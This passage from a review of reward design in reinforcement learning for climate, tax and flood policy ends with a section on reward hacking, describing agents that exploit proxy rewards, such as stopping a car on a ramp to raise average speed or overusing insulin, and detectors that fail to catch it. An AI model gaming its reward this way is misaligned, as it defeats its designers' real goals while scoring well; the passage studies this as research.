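In another experiment, both regions kept the distance reward, but Rudd-Jones and colleagues multiplied the climate damage to one region's economy by a factor between 0 and 1. As the factor fell, that region earned more and the world reached the green fixed point less often. At a factor of 0.25, the region's paths looked very similar to those of a region with the output reward.

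They suggest that such a region gets little information about how carbon affects its output, and so doesn't learn what its own emissions do. A more mechanical explanation is that, with less damage, the same measures leave the region with a larger economy and higher emissions. At the starting level of carbon, a region with a quarter of the damage grows by 2.5% a year without management, instead of 0.9%, and by 1% when it slows growth, instead of shrinking. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the damage factor changes both what the region can learn and what its actions do.

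Under either explanation, the region's behaviour depends on both the reward and the simulator. Someone who saw only the region's path might infer that it was rewarded only for output, although it had the same reward as its neighbour. A modeller could also reproduce a country's record with the wrong reward if an error in the damage estimate compensated for it.

### A motive with an adjustable weight

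Hou, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *InvestESG*, made the assumed motive a number that a researcher can turn up or down. Their simulation has five companies and three investors and runs from 2021 to 2120. A company's yearly reward is based only on its profit. An investor's reward is

profit margin of the portfolio + α · average ESG score of the portfolio

The ESG (environmental, social and governance) score reflects how much of its capital a company spends on cutting emissions, and α is the weight the investor places on that score. With α = 0, publishing the scores made little difference. Mitigation increased as α rose to 0.5, 1 and then 10. The companies' own reward stayed the same, but they responded to the change in the investors' rewards.

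Hou and colleagues point out that their results agree in direction with empirical research on disclosure rules. This is weak support for the assumed motives, since investors who earn more from high scores are unlikely to favour companies with low ones. Another of their experiments shows that a different cause, better information, can have roughly the same effect as a greener motive. When companies in a version without investors could observe the probability and occurrence of climate disasters, the final climate risk fell to about 0.7, similar to the level with α = 1.

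The learning process can also affect the results. Companies in the simulation can greenwash, which raises their ESG score cheaply without cutting emissions. Hou and colleagues calculated the payoffs from fixed strategies and expected greenwashing to displace real mitigation. When they programmed a company to greenwash, it attracted ESG-conscious investors. But companies that learned their own strategies soon abandoned greenwashing, probably because investors early in training had not yet learned to respond to the scores, so the spending brought no benefit. Hou and colleagues take this to mean that greenwashing is less of a problem than they anticipated. However, the result could also depend on which agents happened to learn first, and real companies don't begin with investors who act at random.

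### RICE-N: the same motive under different negotiating rules

RICE-N (2022) keeps the reward function fixed and changes the rules for negotiation. *Exploring Global Climate Cooperation through AI* (2023) tested a version with 27 regions that runs for 20 five-year steps. According to Rawat, each region chooses how much to save, how far to cut emissions, what to import and which tariffs to charge. Its reward at each step is the utility of consumption per person, including imported goods, with the same kind of diminishing returns as in DICE. Warming affects the reward only by reducing the output available for consumption.

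Before the economic decisions, the regions negotiate under one of two protocols:

- In Bilateral Negotiation, each region makes every other region an offer consisting of the mitigation rate it promises and the rate it requests in return. A region commits to the highest rate among the proposals accepted.
- In Basic Club, regions propose a minimum mitigation rate for a club. Those that stay out face a tariff that grows with the gap between their rate and the club's.

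Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) found in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* that both negotiation protocols significantly reduced warming, with a minor drop in production, and spread the cost of cutting emissions more evenly than no negotiation. In the 2023 test, temperatures were also lower when regions used the framework's default negotiation protocol.

Self-interested regions cut emissions further with negotiation than without it, even though their reward formula was the same. The club tariff works because it reduces an outsider's consumption, on which its reward depends. A modeller who responded to too little mitigation by adding a carbon penalty to each region's reward would be assuming that regions come to value different things, when changing the rules may be enough. Another way to get cooperation is to give all regions a single team reward, as the JUSTICE model does, but *Exploring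 Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges that real countries are likely to put their own interests first.

### Learned agreements and penalties for breaking them

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* adds a similar negotiation stage to the environment from *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which has a more detailed climate response. Four identical countries act once a year from 2016 to 2085. Each pays for its own mitigation and suffers damage that rises with the fourth power of warming. It can also spend on prevention to reduce that damage. Its yearly reward is minus the sum of its mitigation, damage and prevention costs, and γ is 0.999.

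Each year, the countries propose agreements, accept or reject them, and then choose their actions. An agreement covers only methane cuts and consists of a promise and a request, each at a level of 0, 0.5 or 1. A country that does less than its highest accepted commitment has a fixed penalty subtracted from its reward.

The study used fixed policies to measure the incentive to free-ride. At medium climate damage, when all four countries make the same effort, each has a total reward of −21.78. If one country does less, its reward rises by 0.09 to −21.69, while the reward of each of the other three falls by 0.09 to −21.87. Higher damage didn't remove this incentive.

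These are the results for medium damage, with ranges across three training runs:

| Policy | Collective reward before penalties | Peak warming | Highest average commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal effort (fixed policy) | −87.12 | 1.51°C | – |
| Learned, no penalty | −89.50 to −88.15 | 1.54–1.56°C | – |
| Learned, low penalty | −85.86 to −85.10 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.68 |
| Learned, medium penalty | −85.57 to −85.25 | 1.47°C | 0.83 |
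| Learned, high penalty | −88.53 to −85.71 | 1.47–1.48°C | 0.32 |

Without a penalty, agreements did not prevent free-riding, and the learned policies did worse than equal effort. With a low penalty, the countries broke 5 to 15 of 69 commitments but still did better than equal effort. They broke none with a medium or high penalty, but with a high penalty they avoided ambitious commitments, and the collective reward fell in at least one run. The study describes this as a trade-off between enforcement and participation.

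The peak temperatures complicate that account, because warming peaked at almost the same level under the high penalty as under the medium one, even though commitments were much weaker. The fall in collective reward must therefore come from costs or the timing of damage rather than from a higher peak. It is also unclear how much of the cooling came from the agreements, since they cover only one of the three kinds of mitigation.

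Each agent's reward includes a penalty for broken promises, which, unlike potential-based shaping, is meant to change the best policy. The study therefore rightly reports the climate reward separately from the penalties. If it had compared total returns, a run with many broken promises would have looked worse because of the penalties, even if the climate and the economy had done just as well.

### From simulated motives to real states

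All these experiments support conditional statements. For example, if regions valued their own consumption and learned in a particular way, a club tariff would increase mitigation. If one of two regions valued only output, the AYS world would seldom reach green growth. Changing one reward at a time also shows which assumptions about motives the result depends on, which is useful even when nobody knows the true motives.

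These experiments do not show what real states want. The assumption that states free-ride on each other's climate efforts is contested. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and found the evidence for it weak relative to its influence. They argue that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who gains and who loses. If they are right, rewarding a region for its average consumption leaves out the main obstacle to climate policy. A coal-mining area and a solar manufacturer in the same country may want opposite policies, but the simulation represents the country as a single agent maximising a single reward.

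Rudd-Jones and colleagues propose training the other regions to imitate historical data, so that a modeller wouldn't have to invent rewards for them. This would base their behaviour on evidence, but the method would be least reliable for an agreement unlike any in the record. Imitation shows how a country behaved under past rules without revealing its aims, so predicting its response to a new tariff or penalty would still require assuming what those aims are.

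## Models that pay a reward every year: costs, welfare and separate objectives

Most applied policy models reward the agent at every step, and the reward is usually a sum of several terms, such as warming, cost and inequality. Someone has to decide what each term measures, how steeply it rises and how much weight it gets. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) treats defining the possible reward functions as a form of agenda-setting power, meaning control over the context in which decisions are made. A minister who receives a recommended carbon tax from such a model may never learn that the recommendation depends on a scale factor in one of the terms.

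### What the weights in GCAM-Gym weigh

GCAM-Gym, the carbon-price environment from October 2026, has one of the most fully documented rewards. In each five-year period the agent loses points for four things:

- Climate, with a weight of 0.40: the square of any warming above 1.5°C.
- Cost, with a weight of 0.30: ten times carbon-tax revenue as a share of economic output.
- Equity, with a weight of 0.15: the Gini coefficient of emissions per person across five world regions.
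- Price stability, with a weight of 0.15: five times any rise in electricity prices beyond 5% since the last period.

The weights suggest that climate matters a bit more than cost, and that equity matters as much as stable prices. But a weight says little without the scale of the quantity it multiplies. These are the changes that would each take 0.1 points off the reward for one period:

| Term | Change that costs 0.1 points |
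|---|---|
| Climate | Warming of 2.0°C instead of 1.5°C |
| Cost | Carbon-tax revenue of 3.3% of output instead of none |
| Equity | A Gini coefficient that is 0.67 higher |
| Price stability | An 18% rise in electricity prices instead of 5% |

With five regions, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.8. Half a degree of warming lowers the reward as much as going from identical emissions per person to almost the greatest possible inequality between regions. The equity term in the reward can therefore hardly affect which carbon price the agent picks.

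The cost and equity terms also don't measure what their names suggest. The cost term uses tax revenue, which isn't a cost to society in the usual sense because a government can hand the money back. Revenue can also fall as a policy gets stricter. A price of $100 per tonne on 30 billion tonnes of emissions raises $3 trillion, while a price of $500 on 2 billion tonnes raises $1 trillion, so the stricter policy is counted as less costly. The equity term ignores income and the distribution of policy costs. If the lowest-emitting region cuts its emissions further, measured inequality rises and the agent's reward falls. Zhang and colleagues call both measures proxies and acknowledge that the cost term is not a calibrated measure of welfare.

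### Similar returns, different temperatures

Zhang and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing carbon prices, with ten random seeds each. Of these, only PPO is reinforcement learning in the sense used so far. For each method, the table gives the best return per seed, averaged over the middle half of the seeds, and the number of seeds in which it found at least one policy that kept 2060 warming to 2°C or less. Returns closer to zero are better.

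| Method | Best return | Seeds that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (CMA-ES) | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Bayesian search started by a language model | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| PPO | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |
| Bayesian search | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random search | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model choosing step by step | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Fixed price schedules | −1.229 | 0 of 10 |

The method with the highest return met the target, but among the other methods a higher return did not reliably mean meeting it. PPO never met the target, although its return was almost identical to that of the search started by a language model, which met it in every seed. Ordinary Bayesian search also met the target in every seed, with a lower return than PPO.

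PPO set a carbon price of zero in every evaluation. Zhang and colleagues had trained it on a simplified stand-in for GCAM, so this is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve in the full model. But it does show that having no carbon price earns a higher return than many policies that meet the 2°C target. With no carbon price, the world warms by 2.26°C and the return is −0.850, which is better than that of any target-meeting policy Bayesian search found in a typical seed.

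Return and success in meeting the target also moved in opposite directions when the methods received feedback one period late. The step-by-step language model's median return fell slightly, by 0.014, but it met the target in eight seeds, up from six.

These temperatures should be treated with caution because Zhang and colleagues found faults in the software that recorded them. For one policy found by Bayesian search, the recorded temperature in 2060 rose from −0.66°C to 1.96°C when they left out a faulty checking step. A search that keeps the highest-scoring runs will tend to keep those with falsely low temperatures, because they avoid the climate penalty. Leaving out the same step changed the zero-price result only from 2.26°C to 2.29°C, so the score for doing nothing seems fairly reliable. It is still unclear how the faults affected the ranking of the methods.

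### Damage after the final year

The environment in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, to which the methane negotiations described earlier were a later addition, charges countries for climate damage, mitigation and prevention. Here they act from 2016 to 2050, and a fast imitation of CICERO-SCM, a climate model that covers 40 gases, supplies the temperatures. The shape of each cost affects what the agents do:

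- Going from 1.5°C to 2°C roughly triples climate damage, because of the fourth power.
- Policy cost rises with the square of effort, so half the effort costs a quarter as much. This favours spreading effort over many years.
- Prevention cost is proportional to spending on adaptation, which builds up a stock of protection that wears out over time.

The final reward also includes the 15 years of projected damage mentioned earlier, and a short example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a measure costs 12 points in the year a government adopts it and prevents 1 point of damage in each of the next 50 years. It is worth adopting in any year. But an agent whose rewards stop in 2050 sees only part of the benefit:

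| Year of adoption | Damage prevented | Prevented by 2050 | Prevented by 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 50 | 30 | 45 |
| 2035 | 50 | 15 | 30 |
| 2040 | 50 | 10 | 25 |
| 2050 | 50 | 0 | 15 |

Without discounting, adopting the measure after 2037 no longer increases the agent's total reward. A modeller who plotted the agent's decisions would see climate policy fade out in the late 2030s and might look for an economic explanation, but the only cause is the simulation's end date.

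During the 15-year look-ahead, emissions grow at their baseline rates from whatever level the countries have reached, and the stock of protection decays. In the example, the agent now adopts the measure even in 2050. However, it still ignores any damage prevented after the look-ahead ends. If the measure cost 20 points, the agent would stop adopting it after 2044, even though it would still prevent 50 points of damage.

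The study describes the look-ahead as a pragmatic form of reward shaping. Unlike potential-based shaping, which preserves the ranking of policies, the look-ahead is meant to change that ranking. In effect, it adds an end-state reward to the yearly ones, because it is given once and depends on the state of the world in 2050.

A modeller can also run the simulation for much longer. JUSTICE, the multi-region model from *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, runs to 2300, so it includes two centuries of effects from a decision made in 2100, but each episode requires 285 yearly decisions. GCAM-Gym stops in 2060 and adds no correction, so the agent has little incentive to maintain an ambitious carbon price in the last period, when the temperature has only five years to respond.

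### From γ to a discount rate

Discounting shrinks late damage even when it falls inside the episode. Lyu (2022), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Mining the Optimal Policy in DICE Model*, turned the economic part of DICE into a learning environment and kept the model's own discount factor, (1 + ρ)⁻ᵗ, where ρ is the yearly discount rate on welfare. With yearly steps this is the same as setting γ = 1/(1 + ρ). The table converts some values of γ and applies them to a loss of $1 trillion:

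| γ per year | Discount rate | Weight of the loss in 50 years | Weight of the loss in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.1% | $951 billion | $905 billion |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | $605 billion | $366 billion |
| 0.97 | 3.1% | $218 billion | $48 billion |
| 0.96 | 4.2% | $130 billion | $17 billion |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | $77 billion | $6 billion |

The CICERO-SCM study used a discount factor of 0.999, Wolf used 0.99 in the AYS model, and Strnad and colleagues used 0.96. These correspond to yearly discount rates from 0.1% to 4.2%. The choice between such rates is one of the largest disagreements in economics, but reinforcement learning researchers can treat it as a technical setting.

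The length of a step also matters, because γ applies once per step. In a model with five-year steps, a γ of 0.95 gives a discount rate of about 1% a year, rather than the 5.3% it would give with one-year steps. GCAM-Gym's PPO agents trained with a γ of 0.99 per five-year step, or 0.2% a year, although Zhang and colleagues scored the finished policies without discounting.

It also matters whether the reward is utility or money. DICE discounts utility, and its utility function already gives less weight to an extra dollar when people are richer. A reward in dollars has no such adjustment, so economists put it into the discount rate instead:

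r = ρ + φg

Here g is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and φ comes from the DICE utility function. With ρ = 1%, φ = 1 and g = 2%, the rate for money is 3%, or a γ of about 0.97. If a designer copies 0.97 into a model whose reward is utility, the model discounts for growth twice. Using 0.99 for rewards in dollars gives far more weight to the distant future than DICE does, so designers should do this only deliberately, though it may be defensible.

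The formula also assumes that the modeller knows g. In a simulator where a bad climate policy can shrink the economy, g depends on the policy and could turn negative. A dollar lost later should then count for more than a dollar lost now. A utility function makes this adjustment automatically, but a fixed γ can't.

After 88,000 steps, Lyu's agent, trained with the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, had learned abatement rates and consumption close to those of the 2013 version of DICE. This is a check on the method more than a result about climate policy. Lyu took climate damage from DICE instead of simulating the temperature, so the agent's abatement could not reduce the damage.

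### Changing what counts as prosperity

The AI Economist, a 2022 tax-design system that Rawat describes, is an early example of a planner that could use different economic measures as its reward. Simulated workers learned to maximise their own utility, which rises with income after tax and falls with labour, while the planner learned to set the tax rate for each income bracket. The planner's reward was either the sum of the workers' utilities, weighted towards people on low incomes, or equality multiplied by productivity.

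The product may seem even-handed, but it contains a strong judgement. Suppose equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and productivity is total income. For four workers with incomes x₁ to x₄, from poorest to richest, the product works out as

2x₁ + 1.33x₂ + 0.67x₃ + 0 · x₄

An extra dollar for the poorest worker adds 2 points, and an extra dollar kept by the richest adds nothing. The product also leaves out how hard people work, so a tax schedule that raised incomes by overworking people would score well. The welfare sum subtracts the burden of labour and gives everyone's utility some weight.

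In a test economy with four workers, the learned taxes scored 8% higher on the welfare sum and 12% higher on the product than a schedule based on a standard formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The highest marginal rates fell on middle incomes. Rawat calls the result suggestive, because the ranking depends on the welfare function and on workers responding only in the simulated ways. In 2024, Mi and colleagues scaled the approach up to ten thousand households in an economy calibrated to US data. According to Rawat, all seven multi-agent learning methods they tried beat the classical baselines on welfare, and households learned to avoid taxes.

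Bäckvall and Johansson compare two measures more directly in World3, the simulator behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. Their agent controlled one parameter for consumption and one for capital. It used up resources faster when its reward was based on the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. They report that when the reward used a version of the index that also covers sustainability, the population stayed higher and collapse came later.

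Health, education and income all fall when a society collapses, so the plain index also penalises collapse if it is summed over enough years. The agent chose its actions by simulating some way ahead and using a neural network to evaluate the states it reached. If it underestimated how bad the later years would be, the sustainability term may have helped by giving an earlier warning, as renewable knowledge did in the AYS distance reward. A test with a longer look-ahead would help show whether the two indices led to different results because they reward different goals or because the agent's foresight was limited. Both indices are also averages per person, so neither rewards a larger population, although Bäckvall and Johansson count one among the better results.

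### Floods in dollars

Money is a more natural unit when both the policy and the harm already have prices. *Reinforcement learning-based adaptive strategies for climate change adaptation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies flood protection for Manhattan, where the cost of building a sea wall and the damage from a flood are both measured in dollars, so nobody has to invent a conversion rate between them. The learned strategy adjusts the plan over the century based on how far the sea has risen. According to Princeton Engineering, planners at each interval face roughly 80,000 scenarios of future sea level and the decisions that might follow.

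Compared with conventional methods of designing adaptive sea walls, the learned strategy reduced expected net cost by 6 to 36% with moderate emissions and by 9 to 77% with high emissions. The ranges are wide because the saving depends on which conventional method is used for comparison. Letting the strategy combine walls with buyouts and changes that reduce flood damage to buildings saved a further 5% and 15%, respectively. It also did better at limiting rare, very expensive outcomes, and lost less when the sea-level projections were wrong.

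Those savings come from responding to new information. They are not evidence that one reward is better than another, since cost is the measure throughout. A dollar reward also has the drawback of favouring the protection of expensive property over cheap property, and under it a buyout at market price counts as full compensation even for a family that didn't want to leave. A single reward for having adequate defences in 2100 would suit this problem poorly because it would not count any flood before then.

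### Separate objectives and trade-off frontiers

In JUSTICE, twelve agents, each representing a large region, receive the same two separate rewards each year, one for temperature and one for global economic output after climate damage and abatement costs. The algorithm draws 100 pairs of weights, trains a set of policies on the weighted sum of the rewards for each pair, and keeps the results that no other result beats on one objective without doing worse on the other. These results form the Pareto frontier, which a policymaker can use to see how much output must be given up for a lower temperature.

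The frontier removes the need to fix the weights before training, but each objective still contains value judgements. JUSTICE scores temperature as 1 divided by the warming. The table compares this with the climate terms in the other two models, counting the loss from the step between 1°C and 2°C as 1 in each case:

| Climate term | From 1°C to 2°C | From 2°C to 3°C | From 3°C to 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|
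| JUSTICE: 1/warming | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| CICERO-SCM study: warming to the fourth power | 1 | 4.3 | 11.7 |
| GCAM-Gym: squared warming above 1.5°C | 1 | 8 | 16 |

In JUSTICE, the step to 4°C counts a sixth as much as the step to 2°C, while in the other two models it counts more than ten times as much. JUSTICE therefore treats each extra degree as less harmful than the last, which few climate scientists would accept. The output objective partly makes up for this because it subtracts climate damage, but warming then counts in both objectives. Output is a world total, so a dollar in a rich region counts the same as one in a poor region. The reward doesn't include equity, which the study measures afterwards with a Gini coefficient across regions.

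Sampling more weights would not fill a gap in the frontier. In the earlier example of three policies scoring (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on climate and income, no weighted sum selects the balanced policy, whatever the weights. Tossing a coin between the two extreme policies would give (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both objectives, so weighted sums could still suit a firm that makes the same decision a thousand times. But a government cannot repeat its climate decision many times, so a coin toss would leave it with either (10, 0) or (0, 10).

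The number of weight combinations also grows quickly with the number of objectives. Two objectives with weights in steps of 0.1 have 11 combinations, but GCAM-Gym's four objectives would have 286. GCAM-Gym's plot of cost against temperature contains 834 policies, 15 of which no other policy beats on both counts. However, all the methods that adapted to results used the same fixed weights, so the plot may miss much of the real trade-off.

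### When one objective is easier to learn

*BoreaRL* (Dsouza, Ofosu and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to manage a northern forest for 50 years. Each year the agent plants or thins trees and chooses the share of conifers. It receives one reward for storing carbon and another for keeping the permafrost frozen. The two rewards can conflict because dense conifers absorb carbon well, but their dark canopy absorbs more sunlight.

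The permafrost reward is

(cooling − 2.5 × warming) / 40

where cooling and warming are the year's heat flows out of and into the deep soil. In a year with 20 units of cooling and 10 of warming, the ground loses heat overall, yet the reward is −0.125. Without the factor of 2.5 it would be +0.25. Dsouza and colleagues chose the factor as a precaution, because thawed permafrost often can't be restored. It is a judgement about risk, and it sits inside one objective where no choice of weights between carbon and permafrost will reveal it.

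Agents trained only on the carbon reward learned quickly and increased tree density to about 1,280 trees per hectare. Those trained only on the permafrost reward barely improved and kept density between 1,000 and 1,020. Dsouza and colleagues warn that this apparent caution may be a failure to learn. Both rewards arrive every year, but even a frequent reward can give an agent little information about its actions. Extra carbon shows up soon after planting, while the effect on the soil is delayed and noisy.

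One PPO agent received the desired weights as an input, so that a single policy could serve every trade-off. Dsouza and colleagues found that the steady carbon signal overwhelmed the permafrost signal, and the agent pursued carbon largely regardless of the weights. It scored 4.7 on average, barely above the 4.3 of a fixed rule that kept the forest at 1,000 trees per hectare. An agent that could skip unpromising sites during training scored 8.5 and covered a much wider range of trade-offs.

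They also tried two other permafrost rewards without the extra penalty for warming. The average permafrost score was 1.5 with the penalty, and 2.1 and 2.4 with the two alternatives, but each score uses its own formula, and the spread between episodes was larger than these differences. The comparison suggests that the penalty isn't the main reason the objective is hard to learn.

### Limits that other gains can't offset

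Some goals don't allow trade-offs. *Modelling the Doughnut of social and planetary boundaries with frugal machine learning* (2025) applies Q-learning to a model based on the Doughnut, a framework in which societies should meet everyone's basic needs without exceeding the planet's limits. The framework follows strong sustainability, which holds that doing better on one indicator must not make up for doing worse on another. The study combined its indicators into a single reward, but acknowledges that this isn't strictly consistent with the principle. Its agent met every objective. In another model, or after less successful training, the same kind of reward could let an excellent school system make up for a collapse in biodiversity.

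A hard constraint is closer to the principle. The agent considers only policies that keep one objective at an acceptable level, and among these it maximises another, such as income. In the example of three policies, a floor of 4 for climate selects the balanced one.

A policy can satisfy a limit on the average while violating it in many episodes. For example, choosing the climate-friendly extreme in 40% of episodes and the income-friendly extreme in the other 60% gives an average of 4 for climate and 6 for income. This satisfies the limit on average and earns more than the balanced policy, but climate scores 0 in 60% of episodes. Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits averages, so a designer who wants the limit to hold in every episode has to specify that explicitly.

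Penalties can replace constraints only while they keep growing as the violation gets worse. BoreaRL subtracts penalties when a forest exceeds realistic limits on biomass or tree density, but it doesn't let the carbon reward fall below −1. Once a year's carbon reward reaches −1, exceeding the limits further doesn't reduce it.

### Fairness over a whole run

Welfare functions raise another problem when they apply to the totals of a whole episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, use one that sorts the totals from smallest to largest and gives the smallest the most weight. Suppose two regions are involved and the smaller total counts double. Applying this function every year isn't the same as applying it once to the totals:

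| Plan | Incomes in year 1 | Incomes in year 2 | Yearly welfare, added up | Welfare of the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 10 and 0 | 0 and 10 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 30 |
| Steady | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24 |

The steady plan scores higher under a yearly reward, and the alternating plan scores higher under a reward on totals. The yearly reward is surely right if the numbers are food supplies, but alternating is fine if they are spending on railways.

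As with the levy and cumulative climate damage, the agent needs the running totals as part of its state. In an example from Siddique and colleagues, two objectives have totals of 10 and 2 so far, and the last action can add 1 to either. Adding it to the smaller total gives 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, and adding it to the larger gives 2 × 2 + 11 = 15, so the best action is to add to the second objective. If the totals were 2 and 10, the best action would be to add to the first, even if nothing else had changed.

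With the totals included, an ordinary yearly reward is enough. Siddique and colleagues reward the agent with the increase in welfare at each step, which is 2 for helping the smaller total in the example and 1 for helping the larger. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the welfare of the final totals minus the welfare at the start. Without discounting, giving the same amount once at the end would rank every policy the same way. The timing of the reward then affects only learning, and the welfare function alone determines what counts as fair.

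The paper aims to maximise the welfare of the average outcome, but its proof covers the average welfare of the outcomes. It treats the two as equivalent, although they differ when chance is involved. A coin toss between totals of (10, 0) and (0, 10) has an average outcome of (5, 5), with a welfare of 15, but the actual welfare is 10 whichever way the coin lands. For a public policy that plays out only once, average welfare is probably the better goal.

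In the experiments, a fairness signal adjusted the choices of agents already trained to maximise a plain sum. In a simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, this gave the most balanced populations of any method tested, with competitive totals. In a harvesting task with four crops, it hardly helped the neglected crop. With PPO, the smallest harvest rose from 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 52 when PPO trained on the welfare function from the start. That training reduced the total harvest by almost a third, and it did not help the neglected crop with the two other algorithms tested.

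### The missing end-state comparison

Several of these studies varied the reward: the AI Economist had two planner objectives, Bäckvall and Johansson used two development indices, JUSTICE changed its weights, and BoreaRL changed both its weights and its permafrost formula. The CICERO-SCM study and GCAM-Gym each kept one reward. None of these studies reports an agent trained in the same simulator on a reward for the end state alone, so their results can't show whether yearly rewards lead to better policies or are easier to learn from.

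GCAM-Gym would be a convenient place to try a 0/1 reward, once someone has repaired the temperature readings. The reward could be 1 if warming is at most 2°C in 2060 and 0 otherwise. Random search found a qualifying policy within 24 attempts in eight of ten seeds, so this reward should be far easier to find than the treasure in Deep Sea. But it would treat all qualifying policies as equally good, even though their costs differ. On the study's accumulated cost measure, the lowest-cost qualifying policies scored 0.333 with evolutionary search and 0.458 with Bayesian search.

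## Experiments in which the reward is a known stand-in for the real goal

A modeller who dislikes a learned climate policy usually can't tell how much of the problem comes from the reward, because nobody has written down the real goal in full. In some experiments, the experimenter defines that goal with a true reward, then writes a proxy reward that resembles it but leaves something out or measures it differently. The agent trains only on the proxy, while the experimenter tracks both. If the proxy return rises while the true return falls, and an agent trained directly on the true reward does well in the same simulator, then the harm must come from the difference between the two rewards, a failure researchers call reward hacking.

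### Nine proxies in four simulators

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the first systematic study of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine proxy rewards for simulators of highway traffic, an epidemic and diabetes treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies weighted the right quantities wrongly, others replaced or omitted a quantity, and one measured the right quantity in only part of the road network.

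| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the fall abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | – |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | – |
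| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | – |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting in place of game score | No | – |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Yes | No |

Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and the other faults caused harm in four of five. Pan and colleagues picked the proxies by hand, so these counts don't estimate how often real designers go wrong.

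They mainly wanted to know what happens as agents become more capable. For each proxy they trained neural networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. They also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its information, each in a single simulator. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but long training did after an initial rise.

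The traffic case shows how an abrupt fall can happen. The agent controls a few cars among many human drivers, and one of its cars has to merge from a ramp. Take an invented example with 20 cars. If the agent's car merges, everyone slows to 25 metres a second, so the average speed is 25. If it stops on the ramp for good, its passengers never arrive, but the other 19 cars continue at 30 and the average is 28.5. Small networks learned to merge, while large ones learned to stop. There is no gradual path between the two behaviours, so a modeller who extrapolated from the smaller networks would have had no warning.

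In the blood-glucose simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, with an emergency visit at $1,350 and insulin at $0.32 a unit. Larger networks lowered the risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more. Many people would call lower risk at a higher cost a success. Researchers choose which reward counts as true in these experiments, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator with health as the true goal and a proxy that put the cost of insulin first.

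Pan and colleagues found that the stand-in and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases where hacking occurred, even in fully trained agents, so a positive correlation gave little protection. The exception was average speed in the merging task. They also tried to detect hacking without access to the true reward, by measuring how much an agent's choices differed from a trusted agent's. Each of their three detectors did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. On the epidemic task, one detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one 88% of the time and another did so only 45% of the time, but the test set had only 13 policies.

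### An epidemic with no political cost

The epidemic case is the closest to the public policies discussed so far. For *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues (2020) built a simulator with epidemiologists. In their experiments, it contains 1,000 people who move hour by hour between homes, schools, shops, workplaces and a hospital with room for 10 critical patients. Each location has its own contact rates, and every contact with an infectious person carries some chance of infection. If that chance is 2%, someone with five such contacts in a day has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of catching the disease.

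The agent plays the government. Each day it sees noisy test results and hospital numbers, but not the true number of infections, and it raises, lowers or keeps the current stage of restrictions, from 0 to 4. Kompella and colleagues rewarded it with

r = −0.4 · max((n − C)/C, 0) − 0.1 · (stage/4)^1.5

where n is the number of critical patients and C is the hospital's capacity. A day at stage 4 costs 0.1 points and a day at stage 2 about 0.035. A day with 15 critical patients costs 0.2, the same as two days of the strictest restrictions. Kompella and colleagues call the scale for the stages arbitrary and say that real policymakers would substitute actual economic costs.

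They also subtract 0.02 for each stage by which the restrictions change. They describe this as a shaping reward, but it isn't potential-based. Tightening by one stage and loosening again lowers the reward by 0.04 instead of cancelling out, so the term changes the goal.

In Pan and colleagues' version, the proxy combines infections with the severity of restrictions, and the true reward also includes a political cost. Agents with larger networks tightened restrictions much earlier than those with smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, which earns a high proxy reward. But these agents also imposed restrictions while hospitals were nearly empty, which Pan and colleagues regard as politically costly because the public sees no sign of danger. More random testing gave agents better information and had a similar effect, with about the same proxy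 reward and slightly less true reward.

Someone who thinks governments should act early, regardless of public opinion, would prefer the larger networks' policy. The experiment shows what happens when designers leave something they care about out of the reward, but it doesn't settle whether that person is right. Such an omission is easy to make. Kompella and colleagues' own reward has no term for political cost, unless one counts the small penalty for changing stage.

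### A definition of hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J for the average return of a policy. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) but J_true(π) < J_true(π′).

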